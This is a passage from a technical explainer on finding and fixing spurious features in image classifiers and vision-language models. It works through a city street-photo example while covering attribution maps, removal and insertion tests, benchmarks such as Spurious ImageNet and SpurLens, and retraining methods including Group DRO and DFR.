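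One researcher reviewed the ten components for every ImageNet class at about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A component counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something that did not belong to the class, the five most strongly activating training images showed the same thing, and heatmaps showed that the evidence was mostly off the object. A second person checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

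Components can reveal features that single units miss. Neuhaus and colleagues compared the two approaches on hummingbirds, using the same robust network. The five most important units all picked out similar images, and none revealed the feeder, which is clearly visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. Units chosen for their average contribution tend to reflect what most images of a class share, whereas components are sensitive to differences between images. Components could therefore miss a feature that is equally prominent in every image of the class.

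### Photographs with only the spurious feature

Neuhaus and colleagues then searched for real photographs that contained a spurious feature without the object. They ranked 9 million images from the OpenImages collection by each component's contribution and checked the top results by eye. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Two people agreed that every photograph showed the feature but not the object.

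Each classifier's score is its AUC, here the probability that it gives a higher class probability to a genuine photograph of the class than to a photograph with only the spurious feature. One minus the AUC is the error rate, the share of pairs in which the classifier ranks the wrong photograph higher. Among networks trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, ConvNeXt-L had an error rate of 19.7% and the vision transformer ViT-B had 15.0%. When the networks were first trained on ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes, the rates were 9.0% and 8.3%.

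Some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and flags, are themselves classes in the larger set, which probably helped. But classes such as "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected. The researchers also use the same components to correct a classifier without retraining, a method they call SpuFix.

These figures do not measure how often classifiers make such mistakes in everyday use, because a photograph entered the set only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already mislabeled it. The set is more useful for comparing classifiers.

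### Ranking images by a spurious feature

Photographs without the object reveal false alarms. To find the opposite failure, where a classifier misses the object because its usual companion is absent, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, sort the photographs that a developer already has. They extended Singla and Feizi's inspection to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gave 5,000 pairs, and people judged 630 of them spurious in 357 classes. Each image then gets a score for how strongly it shows the spurious features of its class:

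spuriosity = average over the class's spurious features of (activation − class mean) ÷ class standard deviation

Suppose the class "trees" has two spurious features, cars and kerbs. The car unit has a mean activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a photograph activates it at 3, which is 2 standard deviations above the mean. If the kerb unit's activation is 0.5 standard deviations below its mean, the photograph's spuriosity is the average of the two, (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. When photographs are ranked by spuriosity, streets with trees and many cars are at the top, and streets with trees and no cars, which the city needs for testing, are at the bottom. For ImageNet's otter class, the lowest-ranked images show otters on land.

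Moayeri and colleagues define the spurious gap as the accuracy on the highest-ranked images of a class minus the accuracy on the lowest-ranked ones. They tested 89 models using ten images from each end of the rankings, and all were less accurate overall when the spurious features were absent. Images at the bottom of a ranking could also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual pose.

Some classes had a negative gap, meaning that models did worse when the spurious feature was present. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to spurious feature collision, where a feature that is spurious for one class is more strongly associated with another. Suppose the city's classifier chooses between "street with trees", "street without trees" and "car park". Cars often appear on streets with trees, but even more often in car parks. A tree-lined street full of cars might then be labelled "car park",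 while the same street without cars is labelled correctly. A developer who only looked for classes where accuracy fell when cars were missing would overlook this. Other negative gaps arise because the highest-ranked images in those classes are often mislabelled or contain several objects.

Each class needs its own ranking. For example, one unit in the robust network responds to flowers, which are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

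The researchers also reduced the computation needed for new targets by reusing a robust network already trained on ImageNet and training only a new linear head, rather than training a robust network from scratch. On celebrity portraits, where most researchers had studied gender as the spurious feature for hair colour, they found that the network also associated brown skin with brown hair. In a collection of faces with gender labels, they found that it associated suits and ties with men and the colour pink with women. The city could rank its street photographs in the same way.

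Because the robust network does the ranking, the test needs only the predicted classes from the classifier being tested. A developer who buys access to a classifier can therefore measure its spurious gaps without seeing its weights. The Spurious ImageNet test also needs the class probabilities, but nothing from inside the network.

The two tests give conflicting results for robust networks. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had the smallest gaps, but on Spurious ImageNet a robust network ranked 37% of pairs wrongly, far more than ordinary networks did. Both results could be right because the tests measure different failures. A network might recognise an otter on land and still label a bird feeder as a hummingbird. The selection of photographs for Spurious ImageNet also put that robust network at a disadvantage, because Neuhaus and colleagues used its components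 to rank the photographs, and it was one of the four classifiers whose mistakes qualified a photograph for the set.

### Comparing region rankings across three models

With the methods so far, people decide by eye whether a pattern is suspicious. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of that judgement with a statistical test called OSCAR, which compares three models. In the street example, these would be the tree classifier under test, a tree classifier trained on photographs where cars and trees are unrelated, and a classifier trained to detect cars.

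OSCAR computes attribution maps for all three models on the same test photographs and divides every map into the same regions, such as the squares of a grid. It ranks the regions of each map by their average attribution, then takes the median rank of each region across all the photographs. This gives one ranking per model, which shows which parts of the picture the model generally relies on.

If the tree classifier ranks regions much as the car detector does, it may be using cars. But the two could also agree for innocent reasons, such as the middle of a street photograph containing most of the detail. OSCAR therefore computes a partial correlation, which removes whatever agreement the balanced model can account for. For ordinary correlations *r* between the test model (T), the attribute model (A) and the balanced model (B), it is

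(*r*_TA − *r*_TB × *r*_AB) ÷ √[(1 − *r*_TB²)(1 − *r*_AB²)]

If *r*_TA is 0.8 and the other two are 0.5, the result is 0.55 / 0.75 = 0.73, so most of the agreement remains.

Achara and colleagues trained classifiers on celebrity portraits and chest X-rays in which the label matched the person's sex or gender in 99.5% of cases. Partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the portraits and 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays. As they added mismatched images to the training set, accuracy on the worst group rose and the correlations fell to about zero for the X-rays and below zero for the portraits.

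A linear probe would not have distinguished these classifiers, because gender could be decoded from all of them about equally well. With one common network design, a probe for gender on the portraits had an AUC of 0.982 for the classifier trained on the most imbalanced set and 0.972 for the one trained on the balanced set. Only the region rankings changed markedly with the classifier's performance on the worst group.

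OSCAR needs labels for the suspect attribute and enough mismatched photographs to train the balanced model. It can therefore only locate shortcuts that someone already suspects. It also assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image, which holds for cropped faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, but hardly for street photographs. The balanced model may also have its own shortcuts, in which case the partial correlation would subtract some of the evidence.

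### Removing one patch at a time

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) score individual photographs and then look for classes with many high scores. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into patches (196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels in their example) and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A transformer can process a sequence of any length, so the researchers can leave out one token and run the model on the rest, without painting over part of the picture. They measure that token's influence as the drop in the model's confidence in the correct label.

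They then compare influence inside and outside a box drawn around the object, using two ratios:

average index = mean influence outside the box ÷ mean influence inside

maximum index = highest influence outside the box ÷ highest influence inside

A value above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object. Suppose the tokens in a box around a tree have a mean influence of 0.002 and a maximum of 0.02. The tokens outside the box have a mean of 0.001, but one on a car reaches 0.05. The average index is 0.5, which is below 1, but the maximum index is 2.5 because of the token on the car.

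Kang and colleagues found ImageNet classes where many images scored highly across several models, often because of watermarks or background artifacts. They also found that the training method made a substantial difference, even between models of the same design. Moayeri and colleagues had concluded that the training data matters far more than the method, because the same classes had large gaps in most of their 89 models. The findings are compatible if the data determines which classes have a shortcut and the training method affects how heavily a model relies on it.

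Most of the effort goes into the boxes, and they only roughly mark what counts as evidence. A box around a tree includes any car parked in front of it, so reliance on that car would count as reliance on the tree. Removing tokens one at a time can also hide a shortcut. If a street has four parked cars and any one of them is enough for the model to answer "trees", removing a patch of one car changes nothing, so every car token appears to have no influence.

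## Testing whether a highlighted region drives the prediction

An attribution map or a dataset search can suggest that the tree classifier relies on cars, but to find out whether cars affect its predictions, the city has to change the photographs. This step is needed even when a map highlights the cars, because attribution methods often highlight a region whether or not the classifier has learned a shortcut from it.

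### Watermarks stand out on every map

Clark and colleagues tested attribution maps on the cat and dog photographs from the earlier example of confounded features. They had 4,800 pictures of each animal. They trained networks in a confounded setting (watermarks on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures), a balanced setting (watermarks on half of each), and a setting with no watermarks.

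They then tested every network on the same photographs with and without the watermark. They computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, two LRP rules, gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients that samples points at random) and deconvolution (an older method that traces activity back through the layers). For each map they calculated the density of attribution on the watermark's pixels, where 1 is the average for the whole photograph.

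The density was about 2 on watermarked photographs and about 1 on the others, regardless of the setting in which the network was trained. If maps revealed shortcuts, the density should have been much higher for the confounded networks. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in density, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training (confounded rather than balanced) explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave a similar pattern, with the watermark's presence explaining 39%.

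Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect salience, meaning how much a feature stands out in the picture. They found much the same with brightness. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.97 on similar pictures but 0.64 when brightness no longer went with the label, so they had learned the shortcut. Yet four of the five methods gave more attribution to lightness in brighter pictures for every network, including those trained only on pictures of normal brightness. The exception, deconvolution, responded to darkening and brightening only when the network had been trained on the confounded pictures, as a good method should.

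### A faithful map can still mislead

The 3% figure comes from comparing only the confounded and balanced networks. When the no-watermark networks were included, the training setting explained 8% to 31% of the variation, because those networks gave the watermark the highest density.

The maps for the networks trained without watermarks may have been right. These networks had an AUC of 0.898 on test photographs without watermarks and 0.847 on the confounded test set, so the watermark changed their scores. The AUC fell less, to 0.871, when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The watermark therefore probably pushed scores towards "cat", though results varied between networks. A map that highlights the watermark here could be faithful to the network without showing whether watermarks predict dogs.

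The balanced networks had an AUC between 0.886 and 0.892 on all three test sets, but their maps also gave the watermark about double the average density. Either the maps are wrong, or the networks detect the watermark and subtract its effect, as they would with a suppressor. In both cases, a developer would be wrong to treat the highlighted watermark as a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution, which may have made the settings look more alike than they were. For example, all the watermark's pixels might count towards "dog" in a confounded network, while in a balanced network half count towards "dog" and half against. The absolute totals could be identical even though the signed totals would differ sharply.

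They also used one network design and the software's default settings. In a further test, they retrained the networks with bright pixels encoded as low numbers instead of high ones. Performance was about the same, but integrated gradients, gradient SHAP and one of the LRP rules now mostly gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was present. This is partly due to the weakness described earlier, that a pixel whose value is close to a baseline of zero receives almost no attribution. A better baseline might have helped. But Clark and colleagues point out that developers can rarely tune such settings, because that requires knowing in advance which regions the map should highlight.

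The finding about the horse tag holds despite the objection, because the classifier's answers changed when Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car.

### False alarms and unknown artefacts

In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the watermark might have influenced every network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ruled out most of this influence in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added an artefact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, then measured each network's dependence on it with a spurious score:

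score = share of images that switch to that class when the artefact is added

They counted only images that the network had not assigned to that class before they added the artefact. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class.

They then compared attribution maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ideal map for a spurious network highlights only the tag. These are the results for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation:

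| Maps compared | Bone age: integrated gradients | Bone age: guided backpropagation | Dog breeds: integrated gradients | Dog breeds: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

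On dog breeds, the maps highlighted the tag almost as clearly for the normal network, which hardly depended on it, as for the spurious network. With plain gradients, the normal network's maps were even closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious network's (0.71). This is stronger evidence of false alarms than Clark and colleagues' result, because the insertion test had shown that the tag rarely changed the normal networks' predictions.

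The last row of the table simulates a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps were fairly similar, so the developer would notice nothing wrong. With integrated gradients, the maps were less alike, but this would hardly help, since a developer usually has only one network.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who were not warned about spurious features gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. Among those who were warned, only the group that used TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV tests how a class score responds when an image's representation moves along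 a concept vector, a direction that separates images with a named feature from images without it, so it can test only features that someone has thought to name.

### Trying a method on a planted shortcut

Another way to judge a map is to train a network to rely on known evidence, though it is hard to ensure that the network does. An early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), compared pairs of models and found some methods prone to false positives. The test assumed that a model would use an object correlated with the label, but the model might have used only the background.

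Zhou, Booth and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by randomly relabeling photographs of two similar bird species. They then altered every photograph that had received one of the labels, for instance by adding a watermark or shifting the hue. Nothing else in the photographs predicted the new labels, so a network with high accuracy had to be using the alteration.

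Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Their attribution maps should have put nearly all the attribution on the altered region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the attribution on regions that covered 40% of the picture, a density of 1.7 out of a possible 2.5. It also worked better on more visible watermarks, although developers most need help with the ones they can't easily see.

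The maps usually showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though its absence was just as good a clue to the other label. In the street example, a map might show why the classifier answered "trees" when cars were present but not why it answered "no trees" when they were absent.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any method before relying on it. The city could give its photographs random labels, paste cars into those labelled "trees", train a network on them, and check whether the method's maps highlight the cars. Methods can disagree, so the city should test the exact one it plans to use. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

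### Removing the suspect object

A removal test measures dependence directly:

1. Choose photographs that contain both the target and the suspect object, and record the classifier's answers.
2. Remove the suspect object without touching the target.
3. Run the classifier again and count the answers that change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with an edit that should not matter, such as replacing patches of road and wall of the same size.

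Suppose the city does this with 100 photographs that show both trees and parked cars, and that its network answers both questions correctly on all of them before the edit:

| Edit | Tree answers that change | Parking answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Cars removed | 38 | 95 |
| Patches of road and wall replaced | 5 | 3 |
| Difference | 33 | 92 |

The 33 extra changes in the tree column are evidence of a shortcut. The 92 in the parking column are what the city wants. The concern there is the five photographs where the network still predicts "cars" after the cars have been removed. It might be relying on shadows that remain after the edit, or on parking signs.

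In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) used their SPIRE method to run large-scale removal tests on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines of the objects. When they covered the people in photographs that also contained a tennis racket, the network's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time.

The grey boxes that hid the people may have affected the 63% figure, but unedited photographs support the conclusion. The network was right about 86.6% of the photographs with a racket and people, and 41.2% of those with a racket and no people. Rackets without people might be smaller or harder to see, which could also contribute to this difference. The two kinds of evidence are more convincing together because they have different weaknesses.

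For one of these photographs, an attribution map suggested that the network was not relying on the person. But the network stopped detecting the racket when the researchers removed the person, and it still predicted a racket when they removed the racket instead. An attribution map can therefore miss a shortcut that the network uses, as well as indicate one that it does not use.

SPIRE reduces each pair of objects to one percentage, so software can test thousands of pairs. Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 and found 29 where removing one object changed the answer about the other at least 40% of the time. A person still has to decide which of these are faults. In a separate test, removing the aeroplanes from pictures of runways changed the answer from "runway" to "street" 50.7% of the time. Aeroplanes are reasonable context, but the new answers were wrong because the edited pictures still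 showed runways.

An audit of the data would not have revealed some of the 29 pairs. Sheep were no more common in photographs with birds than in others, and people were no more common with toothbrushes, yet removing the sheep or the people often changed the prediction. Some patterns were negative, such as a network treating a cat as evidence that no tie was present. A strong correlation also does not guarantee a shortcut. The researchers built training sets in which two objects almost always appeared together, and for five of the 13 pairs they tried, accuracy on balanced data barely fell.

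### Inserting the object

Removal shows whether the classifier needs the cars, and insertion shows whether the cars are enough. The spurious score is an insertion test. For the tree classifier, the city would paste cars into empty, treeless streets and count how many answers change to "trees". The two tests can disagree, depending on the rule the classifier has learned:

| Rule for answering "trees" | Cars removed from a street with trees and cars | Cars added to a street with neither |
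|---|---|---|
| Trees present | No change | No change |
| Cars present | Changes | Changes |
| Both present | Changes | No change |
| Either present | No change | Changes |

A developer needs to test both removing and inserting cars, because removal alone would miss the "either" rule and insertion alone would miss the "both" rule. Real classifiers combine evidence less neatly, so the city should also record how much the score changes. If removing the cars lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.55, the classifier still answers "trees", but the cars clearly affected the score.

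The direction of a change matters too. If removing the cars makes the classifier switch from "no trees" to "trees", the classifier was not using the cars as evidence for trees. It may have been correcting for glare, which the city allows.

### Altering the background or the object

To test whether the background drives the prediction, a developer can paste the target onto a different background, as Bersch and colleagues did, and compare related backgrounds with unrelated ones so that every picture has pasted edges. A developer can also keep only the suspected region. If the city blanks out everything except the cars and the classifier still predicts "trees", the cars are probably enough to produce that prediction. The city should also test a completely blank picture, since some classifiers have a default prediction.

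Adding noise is gentler because it leaves some of the content visible. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise either to the object or to the background of each photograph and compared the effects. They used a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects, and summarised each model with its relative foreground sensitivity:

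sensitivity = (*a*_b − *a*_f) ÷ (2 × min(*m*, 1 − *m*))

Here *a*_b is accuracy with noise in the background, *a*_f is accuracy with noise on the object, and *m* is the mean of the two. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The mean is 0.7, so the result is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean, so models that tolerate noise well can be compared fairly with models that don't. Positive values mean the model depends more on the object.

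On average, most models depended more on the object than on the background, but the degree varied widely. Convolutional networks with adversarial training were much less sensitive to the object, relative to the background, than those with standard training. This is relevant to the conflicting results for robust networks in the previous section, because a robust network can cope well when its usual background is missing and still rely heavily on backgrounds. Relative sensitivity also varied by class. For example, noise in the background often harmed the recognition of ships more than noise on the ship did.

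The researchers also computed Grad-CAM maps for the same models. The maps overlapped the objects to a similar degree across models, even though the models differed greatly in the noise test. A city that chose between two classifiers by comparing their maps could therefore miss a difference in how much they use the background.

When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, vision transformers remained accurate, while the adversarially trained networks were among those that lost the most accuracy. Part of the loss could come from the grey itself, since these networks had rarely if ever seen it around an object.

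### The smallest change that alters the answer

A counterfactual image shows the same scene with something changed, and a minimal counterfactual changes as little as possible while still altering the classifier's answer. In the earlier example with two heads, the tree score was the tree signal plus twice the car signal, or 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Suppose the classifier answers "trees" whenever the score is above 1.5. Removing the trees would leave a score of 2, so the answer would not change. Reducing the car signal from 1 to 0.25 would lower the score to 1.5 and change the answer. The smallest edit that changes the answer is therefore to remove three-quarters of the cars.

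This kind of search can find shortcuts that single edits miss. For example, if a street has four cars and any one of them is enough to produce the prediction, removing one car won't change it. But if the search can alter any pixel, it may find a faint pattern that changes the prediction and means nothing to a person. The developer has to restrict the search to realistic changes, such as removing whole objects, or use an image generator.

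Generators have trouble making the unusual pictures the test requires. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes generating pictures that contradict common expectations, such as animals with the wrong number of legs. In one category, about half of the 158 images failed the researchers' checks. The failures are consistent with generators' tendency to produce familiar scenes, though some images were just ambiguous or of poor quality. A generator that adds trees when asked for a street full of cars would spoil the city's test, so people have to check the images.

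### Control edits

Every edit to an image leaves traces. A grey box has sharp edges, a pasted car may have the wrong shadows, and software that fills in a gap can leave a smudge. If these traces change the classifier's prediction, the developer may wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on cars.

One precaution is to process both versions of the picture the same way. The researchers who made the unusual animals also had the generator redraw their ordinary photographs without changing the content, so that it left similar traces in both sets.

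Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build the precaution into their measure. They study vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in words. For each model they calculate

reliance = error after a misleading edit − error after a control edit

To measure how much a model relies on surroundings, researchers erase an object but leave the things that usually accompany it. For example, they might erase a television from a living room and ask the model whether one is there. As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited picture, such as a fork. If the erasing has made the model less reliable in general, both error rates rise, and subtracting the control's rate removes that effect.

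The subtraction would not remove a trace that points specifically to the television, such as its outline on the wall. The researchers also tested two models with placebo edits, which should make no difference. These edits moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did, so traces probably explain only a small part of the results.

The control has to match the kind of edit. When the misleading edit adds a sentence denying that the object is there, the control adds a sentence confirming it, so that both pictures contain text and only the meaning differs.

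### Vision-language models as classifiers

A city could also classify its streets by asking a vision-language model, "Are there trees in this photograph?" The model has learned from a vast number of pictures in which cars and trees, or roads and fire hydrants, appear together, though it wasn't trained on the city's unbalanced photographs.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested several such models on real photographs. The software asks GPT-4 for objects that often accompany the target, then uses an object detector to find the photographs where each one is most and least evident. In an example similar to the street photographs, Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as warehouses. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

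Results on COCO, averaged over the types of object, were:

| Model | Object present: recognised with the cue | Recognised without the cue | Object absent: reported with the cue | Reported without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

For each object, the researchers compared up to 32 candidate cues and reported the one with the largest gap. Picking the largest exaggerates the gaps, although they were bigger than a random baseline could explain. Photographs without the usual cues may also be harder for other reasons. The GPT-4o-mini figures are dated, since much stronger models have come out, but Qwen3.5, from February 2026, shows the same pattern.

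The researchers then removed the object by dropping the tokens, or image patches, that covered it. On COCO, three models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of pictures with strong cues and 15% to 16% of those with weak cues. In real photographs without the object or the cue, the same models had reported it only 2% to 4% of the time. The edit itself may therefore account for much of the 15% to 16%, perhaps because the missing patches preserve the object's shape. The difference between strong and weak cues is better evidence that the cues affect the prediction, since both sets of pictures were edited the same way. On a completely black picture, two of the three models reported the object about 4% to 6% of the time.

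Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes instead of a list of cues. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used GPT-4o and, after it, human reviewers to pick out 194 mistakes that seemed to come from a spurious feature. In one, a person is holding an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. For each mistake, they generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases where at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature.

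On the original 124 questions, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, and the best scored 37.9%. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the questions were ones that GPT-4o had got wrong. The low scores of the other models mainly show that the same features mislead them too. On the generated pictures with the spurious feature, the best model scored 51%. The models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of the feature alone because the questions were different. The paired pictures without the feature are a fairer comparison.

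Warning a model about spurious features has limited benefit. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16% to 42%, which is still about chance. Hosseini and colleagues tried five prompting strategies, and none closed the gap between recognition with and without the spurious cue. When they told Qwen2-VL the strongest cue for each object, the gap was 8.1 points, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary prompt.

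The cause may lie partly in how these models represent pictures. Hosseini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers. The classifiers had an average gap of about 6 points, similar to the full Qwen2-VL model's, even though they involved no language.

An edit test is most useful if it predicts mistakes on unedited photographs. Mohammad and Younis found that reliance on a pasted word closely predicted which models would be fooled by real handwritten stickers, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models they had not used to design the measure. Reliance on surroundings also predicted which models would report absent objects in ordinary photographs, even after accounting for their general tendency to answer "yes".

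They use these measurements to choose a model for a new place:

predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of questions where the cue misleads

Suppose that cars are a misleading cue in 10% of the training city's photographs and 50% of the balanced city's. A model with an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 30 points would have a predicted error of 8% in the training city and 20% in the balanced one. A model with an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 4 points would have predicted errors of 10.4% and 12%. The first model has the lower predicted error until cars are misleading in about 19% of photographs.

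In tests on new images from two collections, where the surroundings were misleading in most questions, choosing by this formula gave an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when choosing by ordinary error alone. The researchers had predicted an improvement on COCO too, but did not find one. A model's reliance on surroundings also did little to predict its reliance on text in the picture, so the city would have to test cars and watermarks separately.

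## Retraining a classifier to drop a spurious feature

Suppose that editing the photographs has confirmed that the tree classifier relies on cars. If the city still has its training data and can change the network's weights, it can retrain the classifier. The main methods differ in what people have to supply besides the tree labels:

| Method | Extra information | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the data | Group labels, plus object outlines for editing | The training photographs |
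| Group DRO | A group label for every photograph | How much each group counts in the loss |
| DFR | Group labels for a small balanced set | The last layer |
| Attribution penalty | An outline of the permitted region | The loss |
| RR-ClArC | Yes-or-no labels for the suspect feature | The loss |
| CFKD | An expert and an image generator | The training photographs |
| AIM and neural classification trees | None | The design of the network |

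An object detector could label most of the cars. Outlining trees takes much more work, and some features, such as a colour cast, have no outline.

### Balancing the photographs

In the training city, the two matched groups have 450 photographs each and the two mismatched groups have 50 each. The simplest way to break the link between the spurious feature and the label is to discard photographs until each group has 50, but that leaves only 200 of the 1,000. Counting each mismatched photograph nine times in the loss keeps all 1,000, but a large network can memorise the 100 mismatched photographs regardless of their weight.

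Plumb and colleagues fill the small groups with edited photographs. Their SPIRE method has a simple formula for datasets in which half the photographs contain the target object and half contain the suspect object. Let *p* be the share of photographs with the suspect object that also contain the target. If *p* is above 0.5, SPIRE edits copies of this fraction of each matched group to add to each mismatched group:

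(2*p* − 1) ÷ 2*p*

In the training city *p* is 0.9, so the fraction is 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%, which is 200 photographs for each of four edits:

| Edit | Copies | Group they join |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the cars from streets with both | 200 | Trees only |
| Erase the trees from streets with both | 200 | Cars only |
| Add trees to streets with neither | 200 | Trees only |
| Add cars to streets with neither | 200 | Cars only |

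Each of the four groups now has 450 photographs. Trees appear in half of the photographs with an erased object and half of those with an added object, so traces of the editing do not predict the label. If the city had only erased cars from streets with trees, every smudge would have indicated trees, and the network could have learned a new shortcut.

Erasing objects removes the correlation only if the resulting groups are in the right proportions. Shetty and colleagues had earlier erased one of the two objects at random from each photograph, without considering how often the objects appeared together. On the street photographs, this would produce 450 with both cars and trees, 275 with only cars, 275 with only trees and 550 with neither. Trees would appear on 62% of the streets with cars and 33% of the streets without, so cars would still be evidence for trees.

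If the city can edit cars but not trees, it can erase cars from every photograph that has them and add cars to every other photograph. This also makes cars and trees independent, but 90% of the photographs with erased cars would show trees, so the classifier could learn to use the traces of erasure to detect trees. Plumb and colleagues use this version for targets that no edit can change, such as whether a scene is a runway or a street, and they acknowledge this risk.

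They found SPIRE more effective than earlier methods on COCO. It also improved results on two other collections without further training.

### Why the parking target is unharmed

Balancing makes cars useless as evidence for trees. The presence of cars multiplied the odds of trees by 9 in the original training set, but leaves the odds unchanged in the balanced set. Cars still appear in 900 of the 1,800 photographs and determine every parking label. Balancing also helps a classifier learn the parking target, because trees no longer predict parking. The city only has to keep both labels correct when it edits a photograph. For example, if it erases the cars from a street with trees, the "trees" label stays the same but the parking label becomes "no cars".

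Each target also has its own head. In the earlier example, the tree head computed 1 × tree + 2 × car and the parking head computed 3 × car. If the city freezes the rest of the network and retrains the tree head on balanced photographs, the tree head's weights can change to 1 for tree and 0 for car. The parking head keeps its weight of 3 and receives the same car signal, so its scores do not change.

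This guarantee doesn't hold if the city retrains the whole network on the tree labels alone. The shared layers might then represent cars less clearly, or in a way that no longer suits the parking head. To avoid this, the city can freeze the shared layers or train both heads together.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, leaves the photographs as they are and changes what training minimises. In place of the average loss over all photographs, it minimises the loss of the worst group:

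minimise, over the network's weights, max over groups *g* of *L*_g

where *L*_g is the average loss in group *g*. Consider two classifiers for the training city. One answers from the cars with 90% confidence, which gives an average loss of 0.47 bits but 3.3 bits in the mismatched groups. The other answers from the trees and gives the correct label a probability of 70% in every group, for a loss of 0.51 bits throughout. Standard training favours the first classifier, and Group DRO favours the second.

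In practice, the algorithm trains on all the groups at once and gives more weight to those with high losses so far, because this is more stable than switching to the worst group at every step. It can also add *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of photographs in the group and *C* is an adjustable constant. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.05 for a group of 450 and 0.14 for a group of 50, so small groups get more weight.

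Group DRO can fail on large networks without strong regularisation. A network that has memorised its training photographs has almost no loss in any group, so there is nothing left to correct, even if it fails on new photographs from the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needs strong regularisation, either a heavy penalty on large weights or stopping training early. With regularisation, worst-group accuracy was 10 to 40 percentage points higher on two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy remained high.

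### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the representation already contains the core feature and that the last layer merely gives too much weight to the spurious one. It has three steps:

1. Freeze every layer except the last.
2. Collect the same number of photographs from each group, preferably ones the network has not trained on.
3. Retrain the last layer on them.

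The smallest group limits the size of this set, so the training city could supply at most 200 photographs. DFR is fast, but it cannot recover a core feature that training has suppressed in the representation.

Both DFR and Group DRO work well when there is enough data. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for the Waterbirds dataset, where worst-group accuracy was 63.3% with standard training, 90.7% with Group DRO and 92.1% with DFR. For hair colour in celebrity portraits, the figures were 40.3%, 89.3% and 86.9%, in the same order.

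### Penalising attribution outside a region

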